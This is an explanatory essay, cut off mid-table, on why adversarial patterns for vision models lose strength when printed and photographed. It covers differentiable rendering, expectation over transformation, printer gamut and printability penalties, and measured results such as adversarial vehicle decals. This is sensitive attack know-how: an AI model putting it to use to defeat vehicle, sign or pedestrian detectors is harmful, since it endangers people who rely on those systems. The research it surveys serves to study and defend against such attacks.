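# Why adversarial objects lose strength between rendering and fabrication

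## How an adversarial object is rendered, made and photographed

An adversarial object is a physical object whose surface pattern or shape was computed to make a vision model err. The model may be a classifier, which gives a whole image one label, or a detector, which draws boxes around the things it finds and gives each a confidence score. Typical examples are stickers on road signs, printed clothing and full vehicle wraps. The attacker usually computes the pattern from rendered images and then prints it. The printed version often works less well than the rendered one.

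*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into optimising the pattern, manufacturing it, and "re-sampling" it, which for a vision model means photographing it. In the paper's notation, the image that reaches the model is x + R(M(δ), c), where x is the original image, δ the computed pattern, M the manufacturing step, R the camera and c the conditions at the time (light, weather, distance). In a purely digital attack, the image is x + δ, so any loss specific to physical objects must come from M, R or c.

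### Optimising a texture through a renderer

A renderer turns a description of a 3D scene into an image. The description includes the object's shape, the camera position, the lights, and a texture, which is an image of surface colours that the renderer wraps around the shape. Most attacks that use adversarial objects change the texture and leave the shape alone. Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted fifteen works that alter textures and seven that alter shape in *RenderBender*, their survey of attacks that use differentiable rendering.

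A renderer is differentiable if it can compute how much each image pixel would change when a given texture pixel changes slightly. This lets an attacker optimize the texture in a loop. The renderer draws the object from some camera position, the model processes the image, and a loss function measures how far the model's output is from the error the attacker wants. The software then uses the chain rule of calculus to find how each texture pixel affects the loss, working backwards through the model to the image pixels and then through the renderer to the texture pixels. It changes every texture pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, picks a new camera position, and repeats the process. The attacker needs access to the internals of the model, or of a similar one, to do this.

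The renderer typically draws only the object, so attackers commonly paste the rendered object over a photograph of a real scene, as *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes. Pasting does not match the lighting on the object to the lighting in the photograph.

A pattern tuned to one view tends to fail from others. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the pattern for its average success over many randomly drawn views and distortions.

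### What a simple renderer computes

The mathematics of a basic renderer is short. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who introduced EOT and used it to make a 3D-printed turtle and baseball that fooled a classifier, wrote it as

image = Mx + b.

The column x contains all the colour values in the texture. Each row of the matrix M corresponds to one image pixel and contains the weight of each texture pixel's contribution to it. The column b contains everything that does not depend on the texture, such as the background.

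Suppose one image pixel overlaps three texture pixels, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If their red values are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, the image pixel gets 0.40 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.54. Raising the first texture pixel by 0.1 raises the image pixel by exactly 0.05, whatever the other two are. Because of this linearity, the backward step takes little computation. If g lists how the loss changes with each image pixel, then Mᵀg lists how it changes with each texture pixel. The formula holds only for a fixed pose and fixed lighting, so Athalye and colleagues had the renderer recompute M and b for every new pose.

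The formula assumes diffuse reflection, in which a surface scatters incoming light so that it looks equally bright from every direction, as matte paint nearly does. The surface's albedo is the fraction of light it reflects in each colour. A red matte tile, for example, might have an albedo of 0.6 in red and 0.1 in green and blue. Brightness is proportional to albedo, so the texture can enter the formula as a multiplier.

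Real surfaces need a fuller description, the bidirectional reflectance distribution function (BRDF), which gives how much light from one direction a surface reflects in another. For an ideal matte surface, the BRDF is the albedo divided by π for every pair of directions, according to the textbook chapter *11 Modeling Material Surface*. For a polished car door, it is large near the mirror direction and small elsewhere. The University of Washington teaching slides *Diffuse reflection* describe the matte model as the one most often used in computer vision.

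### One texture pixel, from file to model

The table follows one strong red texture pixel through printing, lighting and photography. The numbers are invented for illustration. All but the last two rows give amounts of light, on a scale where a perfectly white matte surface under a standard white lamp would give 1.

| Stage | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour requested in the texture | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
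| Albedo of the printed spot | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Diffuse light under a warm lamp (1.2, 1.0, 0.6) | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| With a faint highlight added | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| After exposure (multiplied by 0.8) | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| After white balance | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Stored value, 0 to 255 | 189 | 120 | 111 |
| What a simple renderer would have stored | 230 | 90 | 65 |

The first change happens in the printer. Every combination of printer and material has a gamut, the set of colours it can reproduce, and the printer replaces any colour outside the gamut with one inside it. A neon green on a screen, for example, is outside the gamut of most office printers. Researchers measure the resulting error with ΔE00 (CIEDE2000), a colour difference scaled to match human perception, on which a value of about 1 is barely visible. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained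 Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4, which anyone would notice.

In the example, a warm lamp then lights the object, so the diffuse light gains red and loses blue. The surface is also slightly glossy, and its top layer reflects some of the lamp's light directly. This adds a tenth of the lamp's own colour to the light the ink returns, which washes out the red.

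*Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual sequence inside a camera. Each point on the sensor turns light into electrical charge, and exposure settings determine how much light it collects and how strongly the camera amplifies the signal. At this stage the recorded number is still proportional to the light. Each sensor point sits behind a single red, green or blue filter, so the camera has to estimate the other two values from neighbouring points, which can degrade fine printed detail.

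The camera then applies white balance. It estimates the colour of the illumination and divides each channel by it, so that grey things look grey. In the table the estimate is perfect, so the warm cast disappears completely, but the highlight and the printing error remain. A real camera often estimates the illumination from the picture itself, so a large coloured object in view can bias the estimate.

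*NeRF in the Dark* (2021), a paper on rendering from raw photographs, gives formulas for one such pipeline. The pipeline first rescales the sensor value z to (z − b)/(w − b), where b is the sensor's black level and w its white level. It then divides by the white-balance gains, multiplies by a 3 × 3 colour matrix, rescales the exposure, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Consumer cameras add a contrast curve and a nonlinear "gamma" encoding, which gives dark tones more of the available values. The table uses a common approximation, raising each value to the power 1/2.2.

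Manufacturers tune these later steps to their own preferences. Delbracio and colleagues note that two companies can produce different-looking pictures with the same processing chip, and that some sell the same camera with different colour settings in different regions. One printed object can therefore produce different pixel values in two cameras side by side. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which such differences strongly affected whether an attack still worked.

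### What the simple renderer leaves out

Several of the missing effects would still fit the form Mx + b if someone knew the right M and b. A specular highlight is the mirror-like reflection of a light source, which slides across a surface as the viewpoint moves. It adds light that does not depend on the texture, so it belongs in b. Roughness, the fine unevenness of the surface, spreads the highlight out and dims its peak. A cast shadow scales down the rows of M for the pixels it covers. Light bouncing off a nearby brick wall scales up the rows for the pixels it reaches and tints those pixels.

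In subsurface scattering, light enters a material and leaves at another point, as in wax or many plastics. To a first approximation, this blurs the print, which spreads the weights in each row of M over more texture pixels. The BRDF cannot express this because it describes reflection at a single point. The textbook section *4.3 Surface Reflection* introduces a more general function for translucent materials.

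Other effects break the linear form. A texture pixel already at the edge of the gamut prints the same colour even if the optimiser makes it redder. Light that bounces from one part of the patterned object to another picks up both colours, so the result contains products of texture values. The sensor can also saturate. If the spot in the table sat in a highlight twenty-five times stronger, all three channels would reach their maximum, and the camera would record the same white whatever ink lay underneath. Where values clip like this, the true gradient is zero, but the simple renderer still computes a nonzero one, so the optimiser makes changes that no photograph can show.

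Attackers model little of this, according to papers that propose replacements for current methods. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, write that current methods usually ignore or idealise environmental light and neglect the material of the camouflage. *UNDREAM* (2025) makes the same criticism of the standard way of optimising patches. Both papers introduce a more realistic simulator, so they have a reason to present existing practice as crude, and not all of it is. Athalye and colleagues added random changes of brightness and colour to their simple renderer because they knew it was rough.

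An inaccurate renderer can also inflate an attack's score in simulation. *UniTexture* (2026) warns that when the rendered object does not match the observed light and material, the attack may learn to exploit rendering artefacts, which are flaws in the simulation that no real photograph contains. To prevent this, it fits the renderer's lighting, material colours and shininess to the model's camera views before the attack begins.

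### Scores and the fabrication gap

One of the two scores that recur in this literature is the attack success rate, the share of test images in which the model makes the error the attacker intended. If a detector finds a car in 50 photographs without the adversarial pattern and misses it in 20 of them once the pattern is added, the rate is 40%. Shrestha and colleagues count only images in which the model detected the vehicle before the pattern was added, because the pattern can't hide a vehicle that the detector already misses.

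Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's accuracy over all confidence thresholds, so a lower AP means a stronger attack. Lou and colleagues report AP@0.5, which by the usual convention counts a box as correct when its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

Either score can overstate the pattern's effect, because covering part of a car with anything may confuse a detector. To correct for this, the experimenter repeats the test with a size-matched control, an unoptimised object of the same size, and subtracts the result. In one of Shrestha and colleagues' simulated tests, a patch defeated a detector in 5.3% of cases and the control did so in 4.9%, so the pattern itself accounted for 0.4 percentage points.

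The fabrication gap is the difference between an adversarial object's success rate in rendered images and its success rate in photographs of the manufactured object. An object that succeeds in 80% of renderings and 50% of photographs has a gap of 30 percentage points. The comparison is meaningful only if both rates are measured with the same object, model, range of views and definition of success.

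Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how much strength adversarial patches lose when printed, though they used flat patches pasted into photographs instead of textures rendered on a 3D shape. They attacked two detectors with patches for five objects, including a car, a stop sign and a cup. Mean confidence was 0.97 with no patch, 0.66 with a digital patch, and 0.90 with the same patch professionally printed as a sticker. The digital patch lowered confidence by 0.31 and the printed one by 0.07, so less than a quarter of the effect remained.

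It is harder to say why the patches lost strength. Biton and colleagues point to colour reproduction, and report that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital patches and the printed ones as captured by the camera. That figure counts even the smallest change as a difference. When they photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds in a controlled laboratory, 78.26% of pixels differed from one picture to the next. The size of the largest change is more informative. On a scale of 255, it averaged 221 between digital and printed patches and about 75 between repeated photographs, so something well beyond camera noise altered the patches. But ink, room light and the camera's processing all affected how the printed patches appeared, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

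The cause of any fall in success rate is similarly hard to identify. An error in the ink, a highlight or a bad white-balance estimate can each push the model's confidence back over its threshold, but the score records only that the attack failed. The pattern may also have been fragile before fabrication. Lou and colleagues argue that optimising for average success leaves particular combinations of viewpoint and light in which the attack fails, and the photographs may include more of these combinations than the renders did.

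Sometimes it is unclear whether there is a gap at all. Shrestha and colleagues' patch succeeded in 12.1% of simulated near-overhead views and in none of 21 usable photographs of model vehicles. With so few photographs, the true rate could still be as high as 13.3%, so they do not claim that there is a gap. They also cannot tell from their data whether a gap, if there is one, comes from the renderer, the printer and its material, or the difference between a toy truck indoors and a real one outside.

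There are four main views on what causes the loss and how far an attacker can reduce it. The first is that randomised distortions are enough, because a pattern that survives a wide range of artificial changes in colour, light and viewpoint will survive the real ones. The second is that the attacker has to measure the real process, including the colours a particular printer can produce and the gloss and scattering of the material. Advocates of the third view expect physically based rendering, which computes images from physical models of how materials reflect light, to remove most of the loss if the simulation is faithful enough. The fourth is that distance, viewpoint and the choice of detector matter more than any property of the surface.

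## The view that randomised distortions are enough

The case for randomised distortions grew out of a dispute in July 2017 about whether printed adversarial patterns could threaten a moving vehicle. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that they mostly could not, because the camera's distance from the object keeps changing, and changes of distance severely disrupted most attacks in their experiments. In *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), Athalye agreed that ordinary patterns are fragile. In one test, a classifier mistook an altered picture of a cat for a desktop computer, but labelled it correctly once the picture was enlarged by a factor of 1.002. But the usual method tunes a pattern to one exact image, so it does not favour patterns that survive enlargement. Athalye instead optimised over many random rescalings and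 obtained a single altered picture that fooled the classifier at all the chosen scales.

Athalye and colleagues then extended the method to solid objects. They concede that nobody can reproduce the true distribution of photographs of an object without perfectly modelling every physical phenomenon involved. In the October 2017 version of their paper, they say they instead used "a crude, high-variance approximation" of rendering and photography. If the random distortions range widely enough, those introduced by the real printer, lamp and camera will fall within that range.

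They also had a practical reason to prefer this approach. They found significant colour error in even the best commercial full-colour 3D printing, and the error varied from print to print. An attacker can correct a printer's colour errors by mapping requested colours to printed ones, but a map built from one print would be wrong for the next. A pattern that tolerates a range of colour errors can be printed without such a map.

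If no real condition is more than K times as common in the photographs as it is among the random distortions, a pattern's failure rate in photographs is at most K times its failure rate under the distortions. For example, if K is 3, a pattern that fails in 5% of random draws fails in at most 15% of photographs. If some real condition never occurs among the draws, no value of K works, and the argument no longer guarantees any limit on the failure rate in photographs.

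Roboticists call the same idea domain randomisation. They train a system on simulated scenes whose textures, lights and camera positions vary at random, and hope that real scenes fall within that variation. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which a detector trained only on such images located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. The parallel is encouraging but loose, because training can adjust all of a detector's weights to cope with the variation, whereas an attacker can change only the colours on a surface, not the model under attack.

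Robotics research also gives reasons to be cautious about very wide ranges. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a range containing the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near that value. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites a theoretical result in which uniform randomisation bounds the gap between simulation and reality, but the bound grows as N³ log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators. Doubling N therefore raises the bound more than eightfold, though the actual gap may be far smaller.

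### The EOT objective

With y* for the label the attacker wants, the objective is

maximise over x′: E_{t∼T} [ log P(y* | t(x′)) ]

subject to: E_{t∼T} [ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε, with every value of x′ between 0 and 1.

Here x is the object's original texture and x′ is the altered one. T is the distribution of distortions, and t is one random draw from it. For a 3D object, a draw includes the whole rendering, including the pose, background, colour errors and camera noise, so t(x′) is the image the classifier receives. P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier assigns to the attacker's label for that image, and E is the average over all draws.

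The logarithm gives extra weight to views in which the attack is failing. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.02 improves the objective as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1, because both changes double it.

The constraint keeps the altered object looking like the original. The function d measures the difference between the two as rendered, and ε is the largest average difference the attacker will accept. Athalye and colleagues compare rendered images instead of textures because they care about what the classifier receives.

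In practice they replace the strict limit with a penalty and maximise

E_{t∼T} [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ].

LAB is a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to a person. λ controls how heavily visible changes are penalised, so a higher value gives a subtler pattern and usually a weaker attack. Each step uses a batch of 40 draws to estimate the average over infinitely many. Because rendering new poses is slow, Athalye and colleagues reuse up to 80% of each batch and add at least eight new poses.

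### What the distortion ranges contain

The table gives the ranges that Athalye and colleagues used for printed objects. Colour values run from 0 (black) to 1 (brightest). A gain multiplies a colour value, and an offset adds to it.

| Distortion | Range |
|---|---|
| Overall gain | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Overall offset | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Gain for each colour channel | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Offset for each colour channel | −0.15 to 0.15 |
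| Pixel noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 |
| Rotation of the object | any |
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Sideways and vertical shift | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Background | solid colours, from (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1, 1) |

The overall gain and offset represent lighting, and the separate ones for red, green and blue represent colour errors. The product of the two gains ranges from 0.35 to 2.6, so a colour can lose almost two thirds of its strength or more than double. The camera distance varies far less, with the farthest position 1.2 times as far away as the nearest.

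A common printing fault shows how the colour ranges work. If a printer's blacks come out grey and its whites come out dull, all colours shrink towards mid-grey. One such error is

c′ = 0.54c + 0.23,

which leaves a value of 0.5 unchanged and pulls everything else towards it. A strong red of (0.80, 0.10, 0.05) becomes (0.66, 0.28, 0.26). An overall gain of 0.6 and a channel gain of 0.9 multiply to 0.54, and offsets of 0.12 and 0.11 add up to 0.23, so the error lies inside the ranges. This assumes that the offsets are added after the gains, an order the paper does not state. If both offsets came first, the gain would shrink them too, and their total effect could not exceed 0.54 × 0.30, or about 0.16.

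The error is also close to the edge of the range. The two offsets add up to at most 0.30, and both must be high to reach 0.23. If every offset is drawn uniformly and independently, the total reaches 0.23 in all three channels in only about one draw in 1,350. *Physical AI* warns about this situation, in which the range includes the real error but the optimiser rarely encounters it.

The rarity may do little harm for this kind of error. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in an earlier paper also called *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how often simple changes to an adversarial image restored the correct label. Changes in brightness and contrast did so in fewer than 5% of cases for two of their three attack methods, and in fewer than 20% for the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression did so in up to 80–90% of cases for some methods. The attacks had no protection against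 any of these changes. Patterns may therefore tolerate a uniform colour shift fairly well even without EOT, in which case the wide colour ranges protect against one of the less harmful changes.

A highlight is different because no random draw can produce it. If two spots on an object have the same colour value, 0.3, and a lamp's reflection adds 0.5 to one of them, the camera records 0.8 and 0.3. EOT as Athalye and colleagues set it up applies one gain and one offset per channel to the entire image, so equal values stay equal. The pixel noise cannot make up the difference, because its standard deviation is at most 0.1 and it varies independently from pixel to pixel, while a highlight brightens hundreds of neighbouring pixels together. The highlight also shifts across the pattern whenever the camera moves.

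Cast shadows cause the same difficulty as reflections, because they darken only part of the object. Recent attacks still model both with random changes to the whole image. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) multiplies the whole image by one random brightness factor, adds noise, and describes the result as covering shadows and reflections, among other things. This simulates a general change in brightness, which is only part of what a shadow or reflection does.

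A defender of randomisation could reply that a pattern may survive distortions it was not optimised against. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that adversarial images optimised to withstand only random noise also withstood rotation, blur and JPEG compression much better than ordinary ones. In *AdvScene*, however, Yuan and Zhang (2026) placed flat patches in 3D reconstructions of real scenes and found that patches optimised only against blur, noise and compression had a success rate close to zero from most distances and angles. Neither experiment included highlights, so it remains open whether robustness extends to them.

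### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues first tested their method in simulation on ten 3D models, including a turtle, a baseball, a sofa and a taxi. They chose 20 random target labels for each model, producing 200 altered textures, and rendered each texture under 100 random conditions. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label in 83.4% of the renderings. The rate varied across textures, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points and a long tail of textures that performed poorly.

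"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a test of two printed objects, a turtle meant to pass for a rifle and a baseball meant to pass for an espresso. The researchers took 100 photographs of each from different positions.

| Printed object | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so the altered colours caused the errors. The results are strong for a method that used no measurements of the printer's colours, but weaker than the authors' research group, labsix, first claimed. Its post *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) announced a baseball "that classifies as an espresso at every angle". The classifier did not label the baseball an espresso in 41 of the 100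 photographs.

Comparing the turtle's 82% with the simulated 83.4% does not show how much was lost in fabrication, because the 83.4% is an average over ten shapes and 200 textures, and the paper gives no simulated score for the two textures that were printed. The printed baseball's 59% could reflect almost no loss, if its texture scored 60% in simulation, or a loss of 36 percentage points, if it scored 95%. The simulated test was also easier in one respect, since the paper's list of its settings includes pose, distance and background, but none of the colour errors, lighting changes or noise that Athalye and colleagues added for the printed objects.

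The size of the loss also depends on the attacker's goal. If any wrong label counts as a success, the rates rise to 98% for the turtle and 90% for the baseball. Real conditions often shifted the classifier from the chosen label to a related one, and seldom to the correct one. After "rifle", the classifier's most frequent labels for the turtle were "revolver" and "holster", and it often labelled the baseball as coffee or a bakery.

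Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, tested flat images both digitally and in print, a comparison missing for the turtle. They altered 102 images so that a classifier would give each one the label it had originally ranked least likely, then tested the digital files and photographs of printouts, taken from straight in front under indoor light.

Without EOT, the attack succeeded on every digital file and on none of the photographs. More than doubling the permitted size of the alteration raised the success rate on photographs only to 1%. With EOT, the attack still succeeded on every digital file, and on 78% of the photographs, so the gap shrank from 100 percentage points to 22. This is the best direct evidence that random distortions remove most of the loss. It is more striking because Jan and colleagues randomised only size, rotation and position,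 and left out the colour and lighting distortions that Athalye and colleagues used. For the same reason, the remaining 22 points do not show how far the full method would fall short.

### What a wider range costs

Each added distortion makes optimisation harder. Athalye and colleagues report that a wider distribution of distortions generally requires a larger change to the object's appearance. A picture that must survive rotation of up to 30° needs less alteration than one that must survive rotation, shifting and rescaling together.

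To see why in a simplified case, suppose a classifier gives the attacker's label whenever the contrast of the pattern in the final image reaches 0.10. If the gain is always 1, a contrast of 0.10 in the texture is enough. At the lowest combined gain in the table, 0.35, the texture needs a contrast of 0.10 / 0.35, or about 0.29, which is much easier to see. EOT optimises an average, so the attacker can choose a contrast between these two values, but the attack then fails in dim light.

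The attack fails if the range of distortions is too broad. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme example of a distortion that replaces every pixel with a random value, which leaves nothing of the adversarial pattern. The attack also fails if withstanding the full range requires a change larger than the limit ε.

How much a visible change matters depends on the attacker's purpose. The turtle has to look like a turtle, so a stronger pattern is a drawback. A brightly patterned vehicle wrap does not hide its pattern, so its designer can use far more of the available contrast. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a survey of more than 150 papers, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) describe a three-way trade-off between effectiveness, robustness and stealth, and say that existing attacks usually compromise among them.

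Even an attacker who ignores stealth loses peak strength by making a patch work over a wider range of conditions. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) optimised square patches of unrestricted colour for 100 target labels over narrower and wider ranges of rotation, then tested them digitally at every angle. Patches optimised over a wide range did better on average but had a lower peak success rate than patches optimised over a narrow one. Fendley and colleagues suggest that different regions of a patch are effective at different angles, and that optimising over a wide range weakens each region's contribution at its best angle.

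The benefit of wider distortions also levels off. Yuan and Zhang tried four strengths of EOT. Patches made without it worked almost only in the view they were optimised for. Weak distortions helped slightly, and strong ones made patches work across a much wider range of distances and angles. Very strong distortions brought no consistent further gain. The distortions that mattered were geometric, such as rotation, scaling and perspective. Yuan and Zhang did not vary lighting, surface reflection or printing errors, so their result cannot show how wide the colour ranges should be.

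Later attackers have mostly chosen narrower colour ranges than Athalye and colleagues did. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), an attack on traffic signs, varies brightness by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2 and contrast by 0.9 to 1.1. *Vision Transformers* (2025) shifts brightness by up to 0.1 and scales contrast by 0.8 to 1.2. The earlier example's shrinkage towards mid-grey, with a gain of 0.54, lies outside both papers' ranges. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) gives a reason to limit the transformations, which is that the optimiser has difficulty converging on a pattern that works when they are overly complex. But the original argument for EOT depended on a range wide enough to contain the real process, so it only partly supports an attack that uses these narrower ranges. If such an attack fails in photographs, the failure is little evidence of what wider ranges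 could have achieved.

Athalye and colleagues do not claim that their crude range is the best choice. They say EOT gives no guarantee for images outside the chosen distribution, and suggest that an expert who needs a stronger guarantee could model the real process more precisely. They also predict that better printing, or a finer model that includes the printer's gamut, would have let them fool the classifier with smaller changes to the object.

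Jan and colleagues provide some support for both parts of that prediction, although they fixed the permitted size of the alteration and measured success instead. When they printed their EOT images on a laser printer with a higher resolution, the success rate in photographs rose from 78% to 91%. In another test, they kept the original inkjet printer and trained a neural network on 200 pairs of digital images and photographed printouts to simulate printing and photography. When they applied EOT after this simulation, the rate was also 91%. This second comparison is slightly confounded, because they added the adversarial pattern to the simulated photograph instead of the original picture. With either the better printer or the simulation, more than half of the loss that remained after geometric randomisation disappeared.

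## The view that printer colour should be measured

Jan and colleagues used a neural network to raise success in photographs from 78% to 91%, which suggests another way to reduce the fabrication gap. An attacker who knows how a particular printer changes colours can allow for those changes while optimising, instead of preparing for every change a printer might make. Shrestha and colleagues make the most detailed case for this approach. They argue that the colours a printer can print on a given material are a measurable property of the hardware, and that experimenters should measure them before optimising a pattern, because afterwards they can only describe the error.

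### How a printer mixes colours

A screen makes colours by adding light, while a printer makes them by covering a white surface with inks that absorb some of the light it would reflect. The inks are usually cyan, magenta, yellow and black. Cyan absorbs mainly red light, magenta absorbs green and yellow absorbs blue. The printer makes green by laying cyan over yellow, so that the print reflects mostly green light. It makes a paler green by leaving some of the white surface bare between ink dots too small to see.

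Vehicle-wrap printers do this on white adhesive film. Powder-binder 3D printers build a solid object in the same four colours by spreading a thin layer of powder, jetting coloured binder onto it to glue and colour one slice of the object, and repeating, as *Preparation and Characterization of Color Photocurable Resins for Full-Color Material Jetting* describes. PolyJet printers jet droplets of coloured liquid resin and harden each layer with ultraviolet light. These printers have gone from three primary inks to six, plus "spot" inks each premixed to one colour, according to *3D Printing of Oil Paintings Based on Material Jetting*.

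Real inks are imperfect filters, which is why bright, saturated colours fall outside the gamut. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cyan ink on a white surface returns 10% of red light, 60% of green and 80% of blue, and a yellow ink returns 90%, 85% and 12%. Together, the overlaid inks return 9% of the red, 51% of the green and 10% of the blue, which makes a fairly pure but dark green. If the printer covers only half the surface, the figures become 55%, 76% and 55%, and the green is brighter but washed out. These two inks cannot make the bright, pure green of a screen. In colour 3D printing, the primary resins set the boundaries of the gamut, and *Experimental Investigation of Color Reproduction Quality of Color 3D Printing* reports that the purity of its yellow, cyan and black inks still needed improvement.

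Colour-management software determines what to print when a file contains a colour like that green. It uses a profile, a file that describes one combination of printer, ink and material. Profiles contain lookup tables that translate colours into ink amounts and back, as the blog John the Math Guy (2018) explains, and the software interpolates between the entries. For colours outside the gamut, it follows a rule called a rendering intent. One common rule moves each of these colours to the edge of the gamut and leaves printable colours unchanged. Another compresses the whole range, so that vivid colours stay distinct but everything becomes duller.

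Either rule can weaken an adversarial pattern. If two neighbouring greens both lie outside the gamut, the first rule may map them to the same colour, removing the contrast between them. The second rule keeps some of the contrast but also changes colours that the printer could have reproduced exactly.

Colour accuracy is a particular problem in 3D printing. *Advanced Surface Color Quality Assessment in Paper-Based Full-Color 3D Printing* calls surface colour management a technical bottleneck for the industry. *The development of a 3D colour reproduction system of digital impressions* tested a system for copying colours from a dental scanner to a 3D printer. The scanner's error was acceptable, but the printer's error made the total unacceptable. Scanners are also easier to calibrate than printers. A simple polynomial usually relates a scanner's readings to standard colour values, but the relation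 between the colour specified in a file and the colour printed is usually more complicated.

The choice of colour-difference formula matters less. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Color-Difference Formulas for 3D-Printed Objects*, compared eight formulas with people's judgements of 440 pairs of 3D-printed samples. Seven of them, including CIEDE2000, did about equally well and usually better than the eighth, the old CIELAB formula. But all eight predict how different two colours look to a person, and a detector may respond strongly to a difference that people barely notice, or not at all to one they find obvious.

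### The non-printability score

Attackers were taking the gamut into account long before anyone built a measured palette into the optimisation. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) introduced the non-printability score in *Accessorize to a Crime*, a study of printed spectacle frames that fooled face-recognition systems. For one pixel of colour p̂, the score is

NPS(p̂) = ∏_{p∈P} ‖p̂ − p‖.

P is the set of printable colours, and ∏ denotes the product of the distances from p̂ to each of them. A pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. The attacker adds this total to the loss function to penalise the optimiser for using colours far from everything in P.

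Suppose P contains a brick red (0.70, 0.20, 0.15), an off-white (0.90, 0.90, 0.85) and a near-black (0.10, 0.10, 0.10). A pure screen red (1, 0, 0) is 0.39, 1.24 and 0.91 away from them, so its score is about 0.44. A slightly different brick red, (0.72, 0.20, 0.15), is only 0.02 from the nearest colour and scores about 0.013.

The score is only as accurate as P. Sharif and colleagues estimated P by photographing a printed palette and reducing the result to 30 colours. Shrestha and colleagues point out that later papers typically use a generic colour set and do not measure the printer that will make the pattern. If the generic set includes pure red, a pure red pixel scores zero even on a printer that can only produce brick red. The score is still in use. *DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023), for instance, includes it in the loss for patches that were printed on T-shirts.

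The formula also has a numerical weakness. Most distances between colours on this scale are below 1, so multiplying many of them gives a tiny number. A pixel at distance 0.5 from each of 30 printable colours scores about one billionth, and the penalty hardly affects the optimisation even though the pixel is far from printable. Shrestha and colleagues use a smooth version of the distance to the nearest printable colour instead:

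L = average over pixels of [ −β log Σ_k exp(−ΔE00(δ(u), c_k) / β) ] / Δ_ref.

Here δ(u) is the colour of the pattern at pixel u, c_k is the k-th printable colour, and Δ_ref is a constant that sets the scale. With β = 0.25, the nearest one or two colours dominate the sum, so the optimiser moves the pattern's colour towards those and the others have little effect. The distance is ΔE00, whereas the non-printability score uses plain distance between red, green and blue values.

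Neither penalty predicts what the printer will do with a file. In the first section's worked example, the printer produced (0.55, 0.14, 0.10) when the file specified (0.80, 0.10, 0.05). That colour is printable, but an attacker who put the same numbers in the file would probably get something duller. To obtain a printable colour, the attacker also needs to know which values in the file produce it.

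### Measuring one printer

A printed chart pairs each requested colour with the one that came out. Shrestha and colleagues printed 216 colours on the printer and material they planned to use for the patch, scanned the sheet, and used markers at its corners to straighten the image. The median error was 14.4, but one colour in twenty was off by more than 24.9.

Most of the colours became duller. Chroma measures how far a colour is from a grey of the same lightness, so vivid colours have high chroma. The mean chroma of the 216 colours fell from 60.1 as requested to 32.7 as printed, a loss of about 46%. An attacker who optimises with the full range of screen colours therefore relies on a far more vivid palette than this printer can produce.

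These figures describe one flat print from one machine. They cannot replace measurements of a powder-binder or PolyJet print, where the white base is different and coloured resin may let light through.

### Two patches that differ only in their colours

Shrestha and colleagues then tested what an attacker gives up by using only printable colours. They optimised two decals, each two metres square, for the roofs of simulated vehicles. One decal drew its colours from an evenly spaced grid of screen colours, and the other from the measured chart. All seventeen recorded settings were the same for both, including the number of optimisation steps, the training images and the cargo marking they had to resemble. The median distance from a colour in the finished decal to the nearest printable colour was 8.0 for the decal using screen colours and 0.0 for the one using measured colours.

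They repeated the optimisation three times for each palette, with different random seeds, and tested the decals on eleven models using three vehicles that they had kept out of the optimisation. Four of the models are detectors, and seven are segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. Six of the segmentation models are "closed-set", with a fixed list of labels. The seventh, CLIPSeg, is "open-vocabulary" and labels whatever a text prompt describes.

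The table gives the mean attack success rate over three runs. A difference counts as clear if every run with one palette beat every run with the other.

| Model | Screen colours | Measured colours | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 (closed-set) | 65.5% | 77.5% | Yes |
| SegFormer-B0 (closed-set) | 10.6% | 14.7% | Yes |
| SegFormer-B2 (closed-set) | 1.2% | 1.7% | Yes |
| FCN-R50 (closed-set) | 18.7% | 21.3% | No |
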